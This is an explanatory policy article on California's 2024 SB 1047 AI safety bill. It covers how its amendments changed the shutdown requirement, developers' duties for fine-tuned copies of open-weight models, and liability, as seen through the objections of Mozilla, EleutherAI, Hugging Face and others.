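# Did California's SB 1047 threaten open-source AI? The claims of Hugging Face, Mozilla and others

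## The bill and what the open-source groups said about it

SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Many critics said it would damage open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. Wiener and the bill's sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety and the youth organisation Encode Justice, said it would not. Legislators amended the text ten times between March and August, so a claim about the bill may be true of only some versions.

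### Open weights, fine-tuning and training compute

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, which is called an open-weight model. The best-known American one in 2024 was Meta's Llama, with more than 300 million downloads according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). People usually call such models "open source", although their licences may carry restrictions. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes openness as a spectrum and stresses that its permissions last, so a developer who changes course cannot take the software back from people who already have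 copies. Much of the conflict between open weights and SB 1047 comes from that permanence.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It changes the weights and usually costs far less than the original training. A hospital can use it to adapt a general model to medical questions, and a malicious user can use it to remove the model's safeguards.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The bill's main threshold was 10^26 operations. The bill also regulated operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach the threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed.

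### What the bill required, and when it changed

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), the final text that both houses approved and sent to Newsom, placed nearly all of its duties on the developer of a covered model. A developer was anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or who fine-tuned a covered model above a second, lower threshold. People who only hosted or downloaded a model were not developers. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering, make a full shutdown possible, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical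 harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from listed causes, or something of comparable gravity. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours to the Attorney General, who could sue over violations.

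The Assembly's amendments tended to come out just after a committee vote, as the version dates printed by the California Legislature and the roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) show when laid side by side. The main dates, all in 2024:

- February 7: Wiener introduces the bill.
- May 21: the Senate passes it, 32–1.
- June 20: amendments follow an 8–0 vote in the Assembly's privacy committee. They widen the protection of whistleblowers.
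- July 3: amendments follow a 9–1 vote in the Judiciary Committee.
- August 19: the largest set of amendments appears in print, four days after Wiener agreed to it in the Appropriations Committee.
- August 22: legislators amend the bill for the last time.
- August 28 and 29: the Assembly passes it 48–16, and the Senate approves the amended version 30–9.
- September 29: Newsom vetoes it.

### The letter of August 8

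The open-source groups' best-known intervention was a letter to Wiener, sent between the July and August amendments. It came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes open models; and Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing them. The groups were working from the July 3 version of the bill, and they copied in the chairs of three Assembly committees and Newsom's office (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face 2024).

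In the letter, the groups thanked Wiener's staff for listening and said that they supported responsible development. They applauded CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers and small companies access to the hardware AI needs. (Under the enrolled text, a consortium would still only design a framework for CalCompute, and only if the legislature funded it.) They asked Wiener to "review several pieces of the legislation" and offered to help. They did not ask legislators to reject the bill or Newsom to veto it, but they closed by calling for "significant changes related to the legislation's fundamental structure".

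They made four complaints.

Under the July text, developers had to identify tests that would give **"reasonable assurance"** that a model would not cause or enable a critical harm. The phrase entered the bill in the June 5 version, replacing a harsher demand that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger. The bill defined it mostly by what it did not mean, stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The three groups called this open-ended and wanted a proper definition, drawn up with open-source developers, academics and businesses.

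They had a point, and others agreed. Context Fund, a group that opposed the bill, called the July version "strategically ambiguous" in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*. But the same clause undercuts a stronger claim made at the time, that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* quotes the clause to rebut Caltech researchers who had called such a guarantee virtually impossible. The definition ruled out this extreme reading but left the required standard unclear.

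In August, "reasonable assurance" was replaced with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts have long applied. The enrolled text lists four things for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. A state agency would also have issued more specific guidance every year from 2027. The enrolled text therefore defines its standard in considerably more detail than the July text did, though the groups had asked Wiener to define the earlier standard.

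The new standard did not satisfy some opponents. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded Google Brain, had already written that a jury might decide years later that a developer's honest precautions were not "reasonable". That objection applies equally to the old and new standards. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a message to Newsom that companies would copy one another's safety practices because conformity would be the safest defence in court. The comparison with other developers' protocols does give companies a reason to do that, but it was one of four considerations, all of which the drafters called "relevant but not conclusive".

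The groups said that developers would have to certify things that are "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify". They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that the authorities cannot expect an open-source AI model to control what its users do without seriously damaging their privacy. They objected in particular to testing duties that extended to covered model derivatives, the bill's term for copies of a covered model, including many modified ones.

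The analogy is weak on scale, because a ransom note is far less serious than a critical harm. The enrolled text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The analogy is stronger on control. A company that has published a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as it could if it served the model from its own machines. Slater defended the same principle more generally two years later, arguing that obligations should follow an actor's "actual knowledge and control".

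The August amendments partly addressed this complaint. The July text required a certification of compliance under penalty of perjury, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), published in Fortune. The enrolled text instead required a signed statement, without the perjury clause, in which the developer assessed what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that its protocol would not be enough to prevent them. An officer could honestly sign such a statement while unsure about the model. The amendments also softened the testing duty, so that the protocol had to identify a procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk. That duty still covered derivatives, so the amendments did not resolve the part of the complaint most specific to open release.

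The July text let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, decide from January 1, 2027 which models were covered. The groups expected computing power to grow so fast that models from startups and universities would soon cross the existing threshold. They asked legislators for clear instructions in the statute requiring the Division to update the criteria regularly, in consultation with academics, civil society, businesses and the open-source community.

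They got most of this, but from a different body. The Division was cut from the bill in August. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would have updated the compute thresholds every year and would have had to consider input from the open-source community, among others. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat reserved for a member of that community, would have had to approve the new rules. The letter should not be credited with the Division's removal, since the AI company Anthropic had asked for that and Wiener had told an audience at the startup incubator Y Combinator that he was open to it, as The Markup reported.

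**The definition of open source.** The groups thought the July text defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model" too narrowly. Developers often release models with legal or technical limits meant to prevent misuse, and the groups worried that the definition would exclude these models. They suggested that Wiener work on a broader definition with a body such as the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

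Legislators deleted the definition instead. None of the fifteen definitions at the start of the enrolled text mentions open source, and the term appears only in the passages on consultation and the Board. This removed the risk of a badly drawn definition, but it also left open-weight developers without a legal category of their own, and so without any exemption or lighter rules attached to one. The same chapter governed developers that published a covered model's weights and those that kept them private, although several duties applied only to models the developer controlled.

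### What the letter did not mention

The letter does not mention the shutdown requirement or legal liability, the subjects of two of the most familiar objections to SB 1047. The groups wanted legislators to divide "responsibility" according to each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. A lawyer could read liability into that, but the groups did not say so explicitly.

Others did raise liability. Meta argued that developers would hesitate to publish their models for fear of being held liable for every use others made of them. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage open releases like Llama. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who wrote that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model".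 Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* made much the same argument in August.

Open-source developers had complained about the shutdown requirement before the bill's text was final. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener responded that amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". That phrase appears in the enrolled bill's definition of a full shutdown.

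### Hugging Face and Mozilla in their own words

Hugging Face's most informative public comment came in July, before the letter. Yacine Jernite, a researcher there, told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's earlier positions, but he objected to the drafting. He said legislators seemed to have pictured large companies building products, when public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models, and those models play an "indispensable role" in the scientific understanding of AI. The bill would have applied to such a coalition only if it had a computing budget above $100 million, which few had in 2024. Jernite's criticism of how the drafters saw the field is still fair. The evidence for the views of Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is more indirect. His company signed the August letter, and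 after the veto Ng thanked him as someone "who championed openness".

Mozilla took a harder position after the bill passed. On August 30, Mozilla (2024) updated the web page carrying the letter to direct readers to a new statement. Mozilla welcomed "many of the positive changes" but was "deeply concerned" that SB 1047 would hurt the open-source community and make AI less safe. It compared the AI industry with the early internet and warned that a few large companies were closing that industry off. It asked Newsom to consider the harm and to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks". Mozilla did not use the word "veto", but Newsom could hardly have followed its advice and signed the bill.

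Mozilla's statement returned to only one of the letter's four complaints, the power over thresholds. Mozilla objected that the Board would oversee them "without statutory requirements for updating thresholds as AI proves safe". The enrolled text required an update every year, so the objection is accurate only in the narrower sense that no clause required the thresholds to rise when models turned out to be harmless.

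### The wider opposition

Several opponents went further than the three groups and asked for a veto. One was the AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched, with Hugging Face among its founding members and collaborators. It had raised concerns in May and repeated them in a short statement while Newsom was considering the bill. It argued that the bill placed too heavy a burden on open-source developers and would lead to less innovation, fewer advanced models within reach of startups, and more dependence on closed models. It did not connect any of these effects to a particular provision.

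Ng (2024) raised much more specific objections in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written before the August amendments. He criticized the perjury clause, the penalties, the vagueness of the duties and the Frontier Model Division's freedom to move the fine-tuning threshold. He feared that open-source contributors without revenue could not pay for the lawyers and auditors they would need. Within weeks, the amendments removed the perjury clause and the Division. Ng still opposed the bill because he thought legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, an objection that no amendment of this kind could meet. After the veto, Ng (2024) repeated that argument in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* and still called the bill "very confusing".

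Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill publicly, as did smaller developers and their representatives. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, had already objected in April in a submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). Four days after the major August amendments, Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the model developer Stability AI, warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might "unintentionally suppress the release of open-source models" (Brooks, 2024).

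People often attribute *Open Letter*, addressed to Newsom in September, to academics. The first three of its 228 signatures are those of Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, and LeCun is number 208, under his New York University title. Most of the others are founders, investors and engineers, and at least four people appear twice. The warning that SB 1047 would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect" is also not the professors' own wording, since it matches, almost word for word, an earlier letter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that Goldman quotes. None of the signatories lists Mozilla, EleutherAI or Hugging Face as an affiliation.

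The personal messages below the signatures are more useful than the letter itself, because some of them explain how the bill would harm open source. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community depends on models that big organisations train, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to publish the weights. On this account, the bill threatened open source less through any duty on small developers than through how a company like Meta would judge its own obligations once other people had copies of its model.

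## The shutdown requirement and downloaded models

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. A company can stop a model on its own machines, but it can't stop other people's copies of published weights, which they can run offline. If the requirement covered those copies, no developer could both publish a covered model and obey the law.

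The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument as early as April. It complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might also be liable for uses they could not control, which would impede open release (CalChamber, 2024). Y Combinator later wrote that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener (2024) quoted and rejected this claim in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*.

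Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet image collection, raised a different concern in Fortune on August 6. She argued that if programmers who download models thought someone might delete one they had built on, they would be slower to write code for it and to work together. Like CalChamber's argument about what a developer could physically do, hers depends on whether a "full shutdown" included copies held by other people, and the answer changed during 2024.

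### How the definition changed

CalChamber read the bill correctly. The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), from February, defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". It defined "person" to include any individual, company or nongovernmental group, so the plain meaning covered a stranger's computer as well as the developer's own. A judge might have taken "a person" to mean the developer, since the developer bore the duty, but nothing in the definition supported that reading. The Legislature kept the same words in the April 8 version.

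The duty lapsed only if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer could then publish the weights without keeping any control over them. Excluding that possibility was difficult for a model more powerful than any then available.

On June 5 the California Legislature replaced "a person" with two parties, the original developer and anyone operating a computing cluster. It also added an exclusion for models obtained under licences that were neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. This describes how people usually get an open-weight model, where the developer posts standard terms and anyone who accepts them can download the file. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented the exclusion as a response to open-source advocates, who worried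 that only closed models could satisfy the shutdown rule.

The exclusion was still poorly drafted. The June 5 text defined "open-source artificial intelligence model" a few lines further down, but the exclusion did not use that definition. CalChamber had reason to call the new wording "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". It also called the wording "altogether insufficient".

The Assembly's privacy committee then rewrote the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on June 18, described the shutdown rule as "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, and the amended bill came out on June 20. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of" three things:

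- the training of a covered model
- a covered model
- all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer"

The committee explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, rather than into the model itself. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

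That assurance was sound, but the bill's words about control applied only to derivatives. The line above them said "a covered model", which on its own could mean any copy anywhere. The committee's reading holds because the definition of a derivative included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the original developer had to be able to shut it down only if the developer controlled it. The committee had brought unmodified copies into its new scheme to close a separate loophole. Under the June 5 text, a developer could have copied its own model onto new hardware, called the copy a derivative and escaped most of the bill.

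The June amendments also broadened the shutdown duty by removing the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. Every developer of a covered model now had to be able to shut it down, though the duty applied to fewer copies.

The California Legislature closed the gap in the enrolled bill. It applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to both the covered model and its derivatives, and it changed "any of" to "all of", so being able to stop only one of the three would no longer be enough.

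That last change most likely came on August 19, eleven days after the letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only three amended versions after June 20, dated July 3, August 19 and August 22. A European Audiovisual Observatory summary of the bill, written when it still contained the Frontier Model Division, gives the second item as "a covered model", without the qualifier. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the bill after the Division was removed, has the qualifier in both places. July 3 remains possible, since the Observatory may have been summarising the June text. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, did not include the change in his list of the August concessions, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, although the list has a section on open source. The sponsors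 may have seen the change as tidying up the text.

### Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz

In a July 1 letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Wiener called the phrase "kill switch" "evocative but misleading". He wrote that the shutdown rule applied only to models within the developer's control. He said that he had always intended this, that he believed the bill had never required anything else, and that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear".

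Wiener may well have intended this from the start, but it is hard to reconcile with the February definition, which covered all copies in the possession of "a person". "Crystal clear" was also an overstatement, because one of the three items in the text had no qualifier. But by the time he wrote, he was right that a lab that published its weights did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, because the June 20 text did not require it.

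Andreessen Horowitz replied a month later in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated August 2, telling Wiener that some of his legal claims were "inconsistent with a plain reading of the proposed bill". The firm said that the bill's kill switch requirement placed excessive burdens on new models and that the bill was biased towards closed models over open ones. It also warned that startups relying on a covered model "may suddenly lose access" if the Attorney General ordered the developer to shut it down.

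This could have happened, but mainly to customers of closed models. They reach the model through the developer's servers and lose it when those servers stop, whereas a startup with its own copy of the weights still has the model. If anything, the firm's example is a reason to build on open weights. The Attorney General would also have needed a court to grant the order.

The bill's remedies gave the worry some basis. Under the June 5 text, a court could order a full shutdown or make a violator delete the model and its weights. Calvin noted that the August amendments removed explicit mention of both remedies. The enrolled text still allowed injunctions and any other relief a court thought appropriate, so a judge could have ordered a lab to stop running its model. Such an order would normally bind the lab, and would not by itself delete a copy that a university had already downloaded.

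### One model, three copies

Suppose a lab trains a covered model, runs it on its own servers and publishes the weights under a standard licence. A university downloads the weights and runs a copy on its own machines. A startup runs another copy on servers it rents from a cloud company. Neither trains the model further. The table shows whether SB 1047 would have required the lab to be able to shut down each copy.

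| Copy | June 5 text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own | Yes, unless the model qualified for the exemption | Yes |
| The university's | No | No |
| The startup's | No, but only because of the licence exclusion | No |

The startup's copy is the difficult case. If the cloud company operated a computing cluster, it was one of the two parties named on June 5, and the main definition covered the copy in its custody. The lab would then have needed a way to stop a program running on another company's hardware under the startup's account. The licence exclusion removed that problem because the startup had accepted the same terms as everybody else. If the startup had negotiated its own licence with the lab, the exclusion would not have applied, and CalChamber's objection would still have been valid for that copy in June.

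Under the enrolled text, the answer is the same whatever the licence. The startup decides when its copy runs, so the lab does not control it. The bill never defined control, and a lawyer could argue that a developer keeps some control through a licence it can terminate. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* takes the simpler view that once a developer has released the weights, it does not control the copies other people use. That is surely the better reading, because the duty is to be able to stop a model promptly, and ending a licence does not stop a computer from running it.

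### What cluster operators had to be able to switch off

The operator of the computing cluster the startup rented also had duties under section 22604, which applied when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model". The operator had to record who the customer was and how it paid, find out whether it meant to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources. Breaking these rules could cost an operator up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

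The scope of this shutdown duty changed as the bill was amended. The June 5 text required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency". The June 20 text dropped the emergency condition and limited the duty to resources used to train a covered model, so it would not have applied to a customer who only ran a downloaded one. The enrolled text included such customers again by covering resources used to "train or operate models under the customer's control", and it did not say that these had to be covered models. Legislators therefore extended the duty of companies that rent out hardware while freeing developers from responsibility for shutting down downloaded copies. Wiener's July letter said that the shutdown provision applied only to models within the developer's control, and did not mention the hardware companies' duty.

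The shutdown requirement would never have applied to most startups. A leading AI chip in 2024 could perform between 10^15 and a few times 10^15 operations per second, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Reaching the bill's threshold for a computing cluster, 10^20 operations per second, therefore took tens of thousands of such chips. A startup renting one server with eight of them would have needed at least about a century to perform the 10^26 operations that made a new model a covered model.

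A company serving a popular open-weight model to millions of people, however, could plausibly have crossed the computing threshold in section 22604 without training anything. The section gave no period over which to count a customer's computing. Covered models also included some made by fine-tuning, for which the threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, so a cautious operator might have applied those lower figures.

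Li had a point about a customer of that size, because the bill would have required the data centre's operator to be able to switch off the customer's model. But a data centre can always cut off a tenant, even without such a law, and section 22604 did not say when an operator had to do it. The customer would also have kept the weights and could have taken them to another host.

For everyone else who downloaded a model, her fear had little basis in the text by August. The developer did not have to be able to shut down their copies, and the bill gave it no power to delete them. People who used a covered model through the developer's own service were more exposed to a shutdown. The enrolled text gave them one limited protection by requiring a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, where appropriate, whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

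CalChamber's claim was right from February until June 5 for any model whose developer could not rule out hazardous capabilities. For the next two weeks it was right only in unusual cases, such as a separately negotiated licence for a copy on a large cluster. From June 20 it was wrong on the better reading of the bill, and the enrolled text left no serious doubt. By then, a lab that published its weights had fewer copies that it needed to be able to shut down than a lab that kept every copy on its own servers. But the lab that published could not take its weights back if they proved dangerous, and that mattered for the bill's separate duty to take care over what other people's modified copies might do.

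## Responsibility for modified copies, and who could be sued

Open-source advocates' best argument against SB 1047 was that it would have required developers to consider what other people might do to their models after release. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't prevent this and may never learn of it. If the law holds the developer responsible for the altered copy, a cautious developer would keep the weights private.

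Jeremy Howard made an early version of this argument on April 29, writing that the creator of a model can no more ensure that nobody uses it for harm than the creator of a web browser or a calculator can. If creators were liable, he argued, only big businesses "with well funded legal teams" could make such tools. He did not mention fine-tuning in his objections to the bill, and his list of objectionable sections leaves out the definition of a derivative model, which would have strengthened his case. Under the April 16 version of the bill, which was current when he wrote, every modified copy was a derivative, however much further training it had received, and the duties stayed with the original developer. A dangerous capability also counted against a model even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

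In late July, when the July 3 text was current, the journalist Timothy Lee raised the problem of modified copies in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta had just released Llama 3.1, whose largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Lee wrote that Meta's next generation of models could easily cross it. Meta trains its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but research had shown that fine-tuning easily removes such refusals. Lee concluded that if Meta had to certify that altered versions posed no unreasonable risk, it might be able to comply only by withholding the weights.

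The strength of this argument depends on what the model can do once its refusals are removed. If the modified copy gives no real help to someone building a weapon or attacking a power grid, the developer has little to fear from publishing the model. If it does help, refusals are poor protection because they are so easy to remove. The developer then needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or a good reason to think the remaining risk is acceptable.

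### When responsibility passed to the fine-tuner

On June 5, legislators set the first limit by excluding from the definition of a derivative any model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used for the original training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported the bill, called this "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

On June 20 a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations replaced the percentage. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, this raised the limit only from 25 to 30 percent of the original training compute. The limit for a model trained with ten times as much compute fell from 25 to 3 percent, so its original developer was responsible for a much narrower range of modified copies.

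The August amendments added a second condition, that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million. Calvin presented this as a permanent protection for the open-source ecosystem, since no agency could change the figure. He added that only a person's own fine-tuning would count toward the threshold, not earlier changes by others. The condition protected people who fine-tune models but did not help the developer who had published the original, who remained responsible for any copy whose fine-tuning fell short of either figure.

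Some of the bill's supporters overstated how easily responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told members of Congress that it did so once training costs exceeded $10 million (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). But the bill also required the fine-tuning to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Understanding AI put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. Someone could therefore have spent $25 million altering a model without taking over responsibility for it.

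In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the original developer would be guaranteeing a model's safety through further training that used nearly a third as much compute as the original, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million used to train GPT-4. The committee kept the threshold but let the Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027.

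A developer can afford to remove the refusals from its own model before release and test what the model will do without them, but it can't cheaply find out what someone else might train the model to do with $25 million of computing. Brooks complained in August that developers had to guarantee a model's safety even after "ten million dollars of modification by sophisticated bad actors". His figure was, if anything, too low, but "guarantee" was wrong by then, because the standard had become reasonable care.

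A lower threshold would have given developers only limited help. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommended that federal rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They estimated that about this much extra training produces a detectable improvement in general performance. Removing safeguards takes far less compute, so the original developer would still have had to address copies modified in that way.

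### What the developer had to do before release

Under the enrolled text, a developer would have needed a written testing procedure before training a covered model. The procedure had to cover derivatives as well as the model itself. It also had to assess post-training modifications, defined to include fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools and removing its safeguards. In practice, a developer would have had to attack its own model as a hostile fine-tuner would. The developer would also have had to consider whether people could use the model to make such modifications or to build another covered model.

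Before release, the developer had to assess the model and take reasonable care over safeguards for the model and its derivatives. Unlike other duties, the safeguards duty was not limited to derivatives that the developer controlled, and a court would probably have treated this difference as deliberate.

| Duty in the enrolled text | Limited to derivatives the developer controlled? |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | Yes |
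| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Yes |
| Report safety incidents | Yes |
| Test for critical harm | No |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | No |
| Make harmful actions traceable to the model | No |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | No, though the wording is arguable |

The tracing duty looks the least suited to open release. Brooks compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that it is essentially impossible for companies that release their code to track the changes other people make. But the bill required only reasonable care, and only "to the extent reasonably possible", which may be very little for a downloaded model.

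The last duty was to withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that "the covered model or covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The June 5 text had plainly included the risk from "a derivative model based on it". Under the final wording, a developer could have argued that "the" derivative meant a copy it had released itself, not a version altered by a stranger. The developer would still have had to explain why publishing weights that someone could cheaply make dangerous did not "materially enable" the harm that followed.

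The bill's definition of critical harm excluded three kinds of harm. The first exclusion, for harm from publicly available information, was narrow. Calvin noted that it would not cover an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. The second was for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm. The third was for harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway.

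Someone who removes the safeguards from a $100 million model for a few thousand dollars could rarely have trained an equivalent, so this question would often count against the developer of the most capable open model. It would help a developer whose rival had already published equally capable weights. Even then, that developer could not have relied on the exclusion for public information, because information available only from another covered model did not count as public.

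### A gap in the definition of a derivative

The August amendments also introduced what looks like a drafting mistake. In July, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The enrolled text kept that upper limit but also required that the cost of the computing "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, the definition covers a copy that cost $20 million to fine-tune and omits one that cost $500. The drafters seem to have copied the cost clause from the definition of a covered model, where a minimum makes sense.

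Nearly every fine-tuned copy would fall into this gap. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. For a $100 million model, that is under $1 million.

Law firms described the clause differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated it as written. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, took it to mean at least 3 × 10^25 operations worth more than $10 million, which would make these derivatives identical to new covered models. Pillsbury counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. The sponsors' summary defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is surely what legislators meant.

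Even the literal reading would not have freed developers from responsibility for modified copies. A copy "combined with other software" was also a derivative, and most people who use a model combine it with other software. The testing procedure still had to cover fine-tuning of any size. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the original model from materially enabling a critical harm, which it might do if someone could cheaply turn it into a dangerous copy.

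Falling computing prices could have opened another gap. If computing became two-thirds cheaper than in 2024, reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million. If prices fell further, someone could exceed that threshold for less than $10 million, and the resulting model would be neither a new covered model nor, under the fine-tuning clause, a derivative. The Government Operations Agency could have closed this gap from 2027 by raising the compute threshold.

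### Lawsuits and penalties

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking the bill's safety duties. Employees could have asked a court for an injunction under the whistleblower rules, but the victim of an attack could not have sued under the bill.

SB 1047 would have left other laws and remedies in place, so a person injured through someone else's carelessness could still have sued for negligence. The bill did not specify whether a victim could use a breach of its duties to help prove negligence, so a court would have had to decide.

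The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty from a developer for violating its safety duties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a "critical harm" as the bill defined it. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a later violation it was 30 percent. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

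Damages were potentially a much larger risk, because the bill set no cap on them and allowed punitive damages as well. If a court held a developer responsible for the full cost of a $500 million cyberattack, compensation alone would be fifty times the maximum penalty for a first violation. A company could not safely have avoided liability by publishing weights through a shell company, because courts could hold affiliates jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to escape it.

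The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction without waiting for harm. Calvin noted that California law reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury. For an open-weight model, an injunction would have been most useful before release.

Some opponents also objected to criminal liability. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* called the bill's combination of criminal liability, civil liability and the precautionary principle "incompatible with the way open-source software has been developed". The sponsors said the bill's only criminal penalty had been the perjury clause, which the August amendments removed. Existing law on false documents would still have applied to an officer who lied to the Attorney General.

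The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for violating it, or that shifted that liability to other people in exchange for access to the developer's products. This matters for open licences, which usually disclaim liability and sometimes require users to cover the developer's legal costs. The clause would not have voided a whole licence or affected disclaimers for ordinary faults. A disclaimer would not have protected the developer from the Attorney General anyway, since the Attorney General had never agreed to it. In practice, the clause would mainly have affected indemnities. Meta, for example, could not have used its licence to make a startup pay a penalty that a court had imposed on Meta. A licence could still have prohibited dangerous modifications. A court would also have had to decide whether such a ban counted towards reasonable care, and a ban is unlikely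 to stop someone planning an attack.

### What counted as an unreasonable risk

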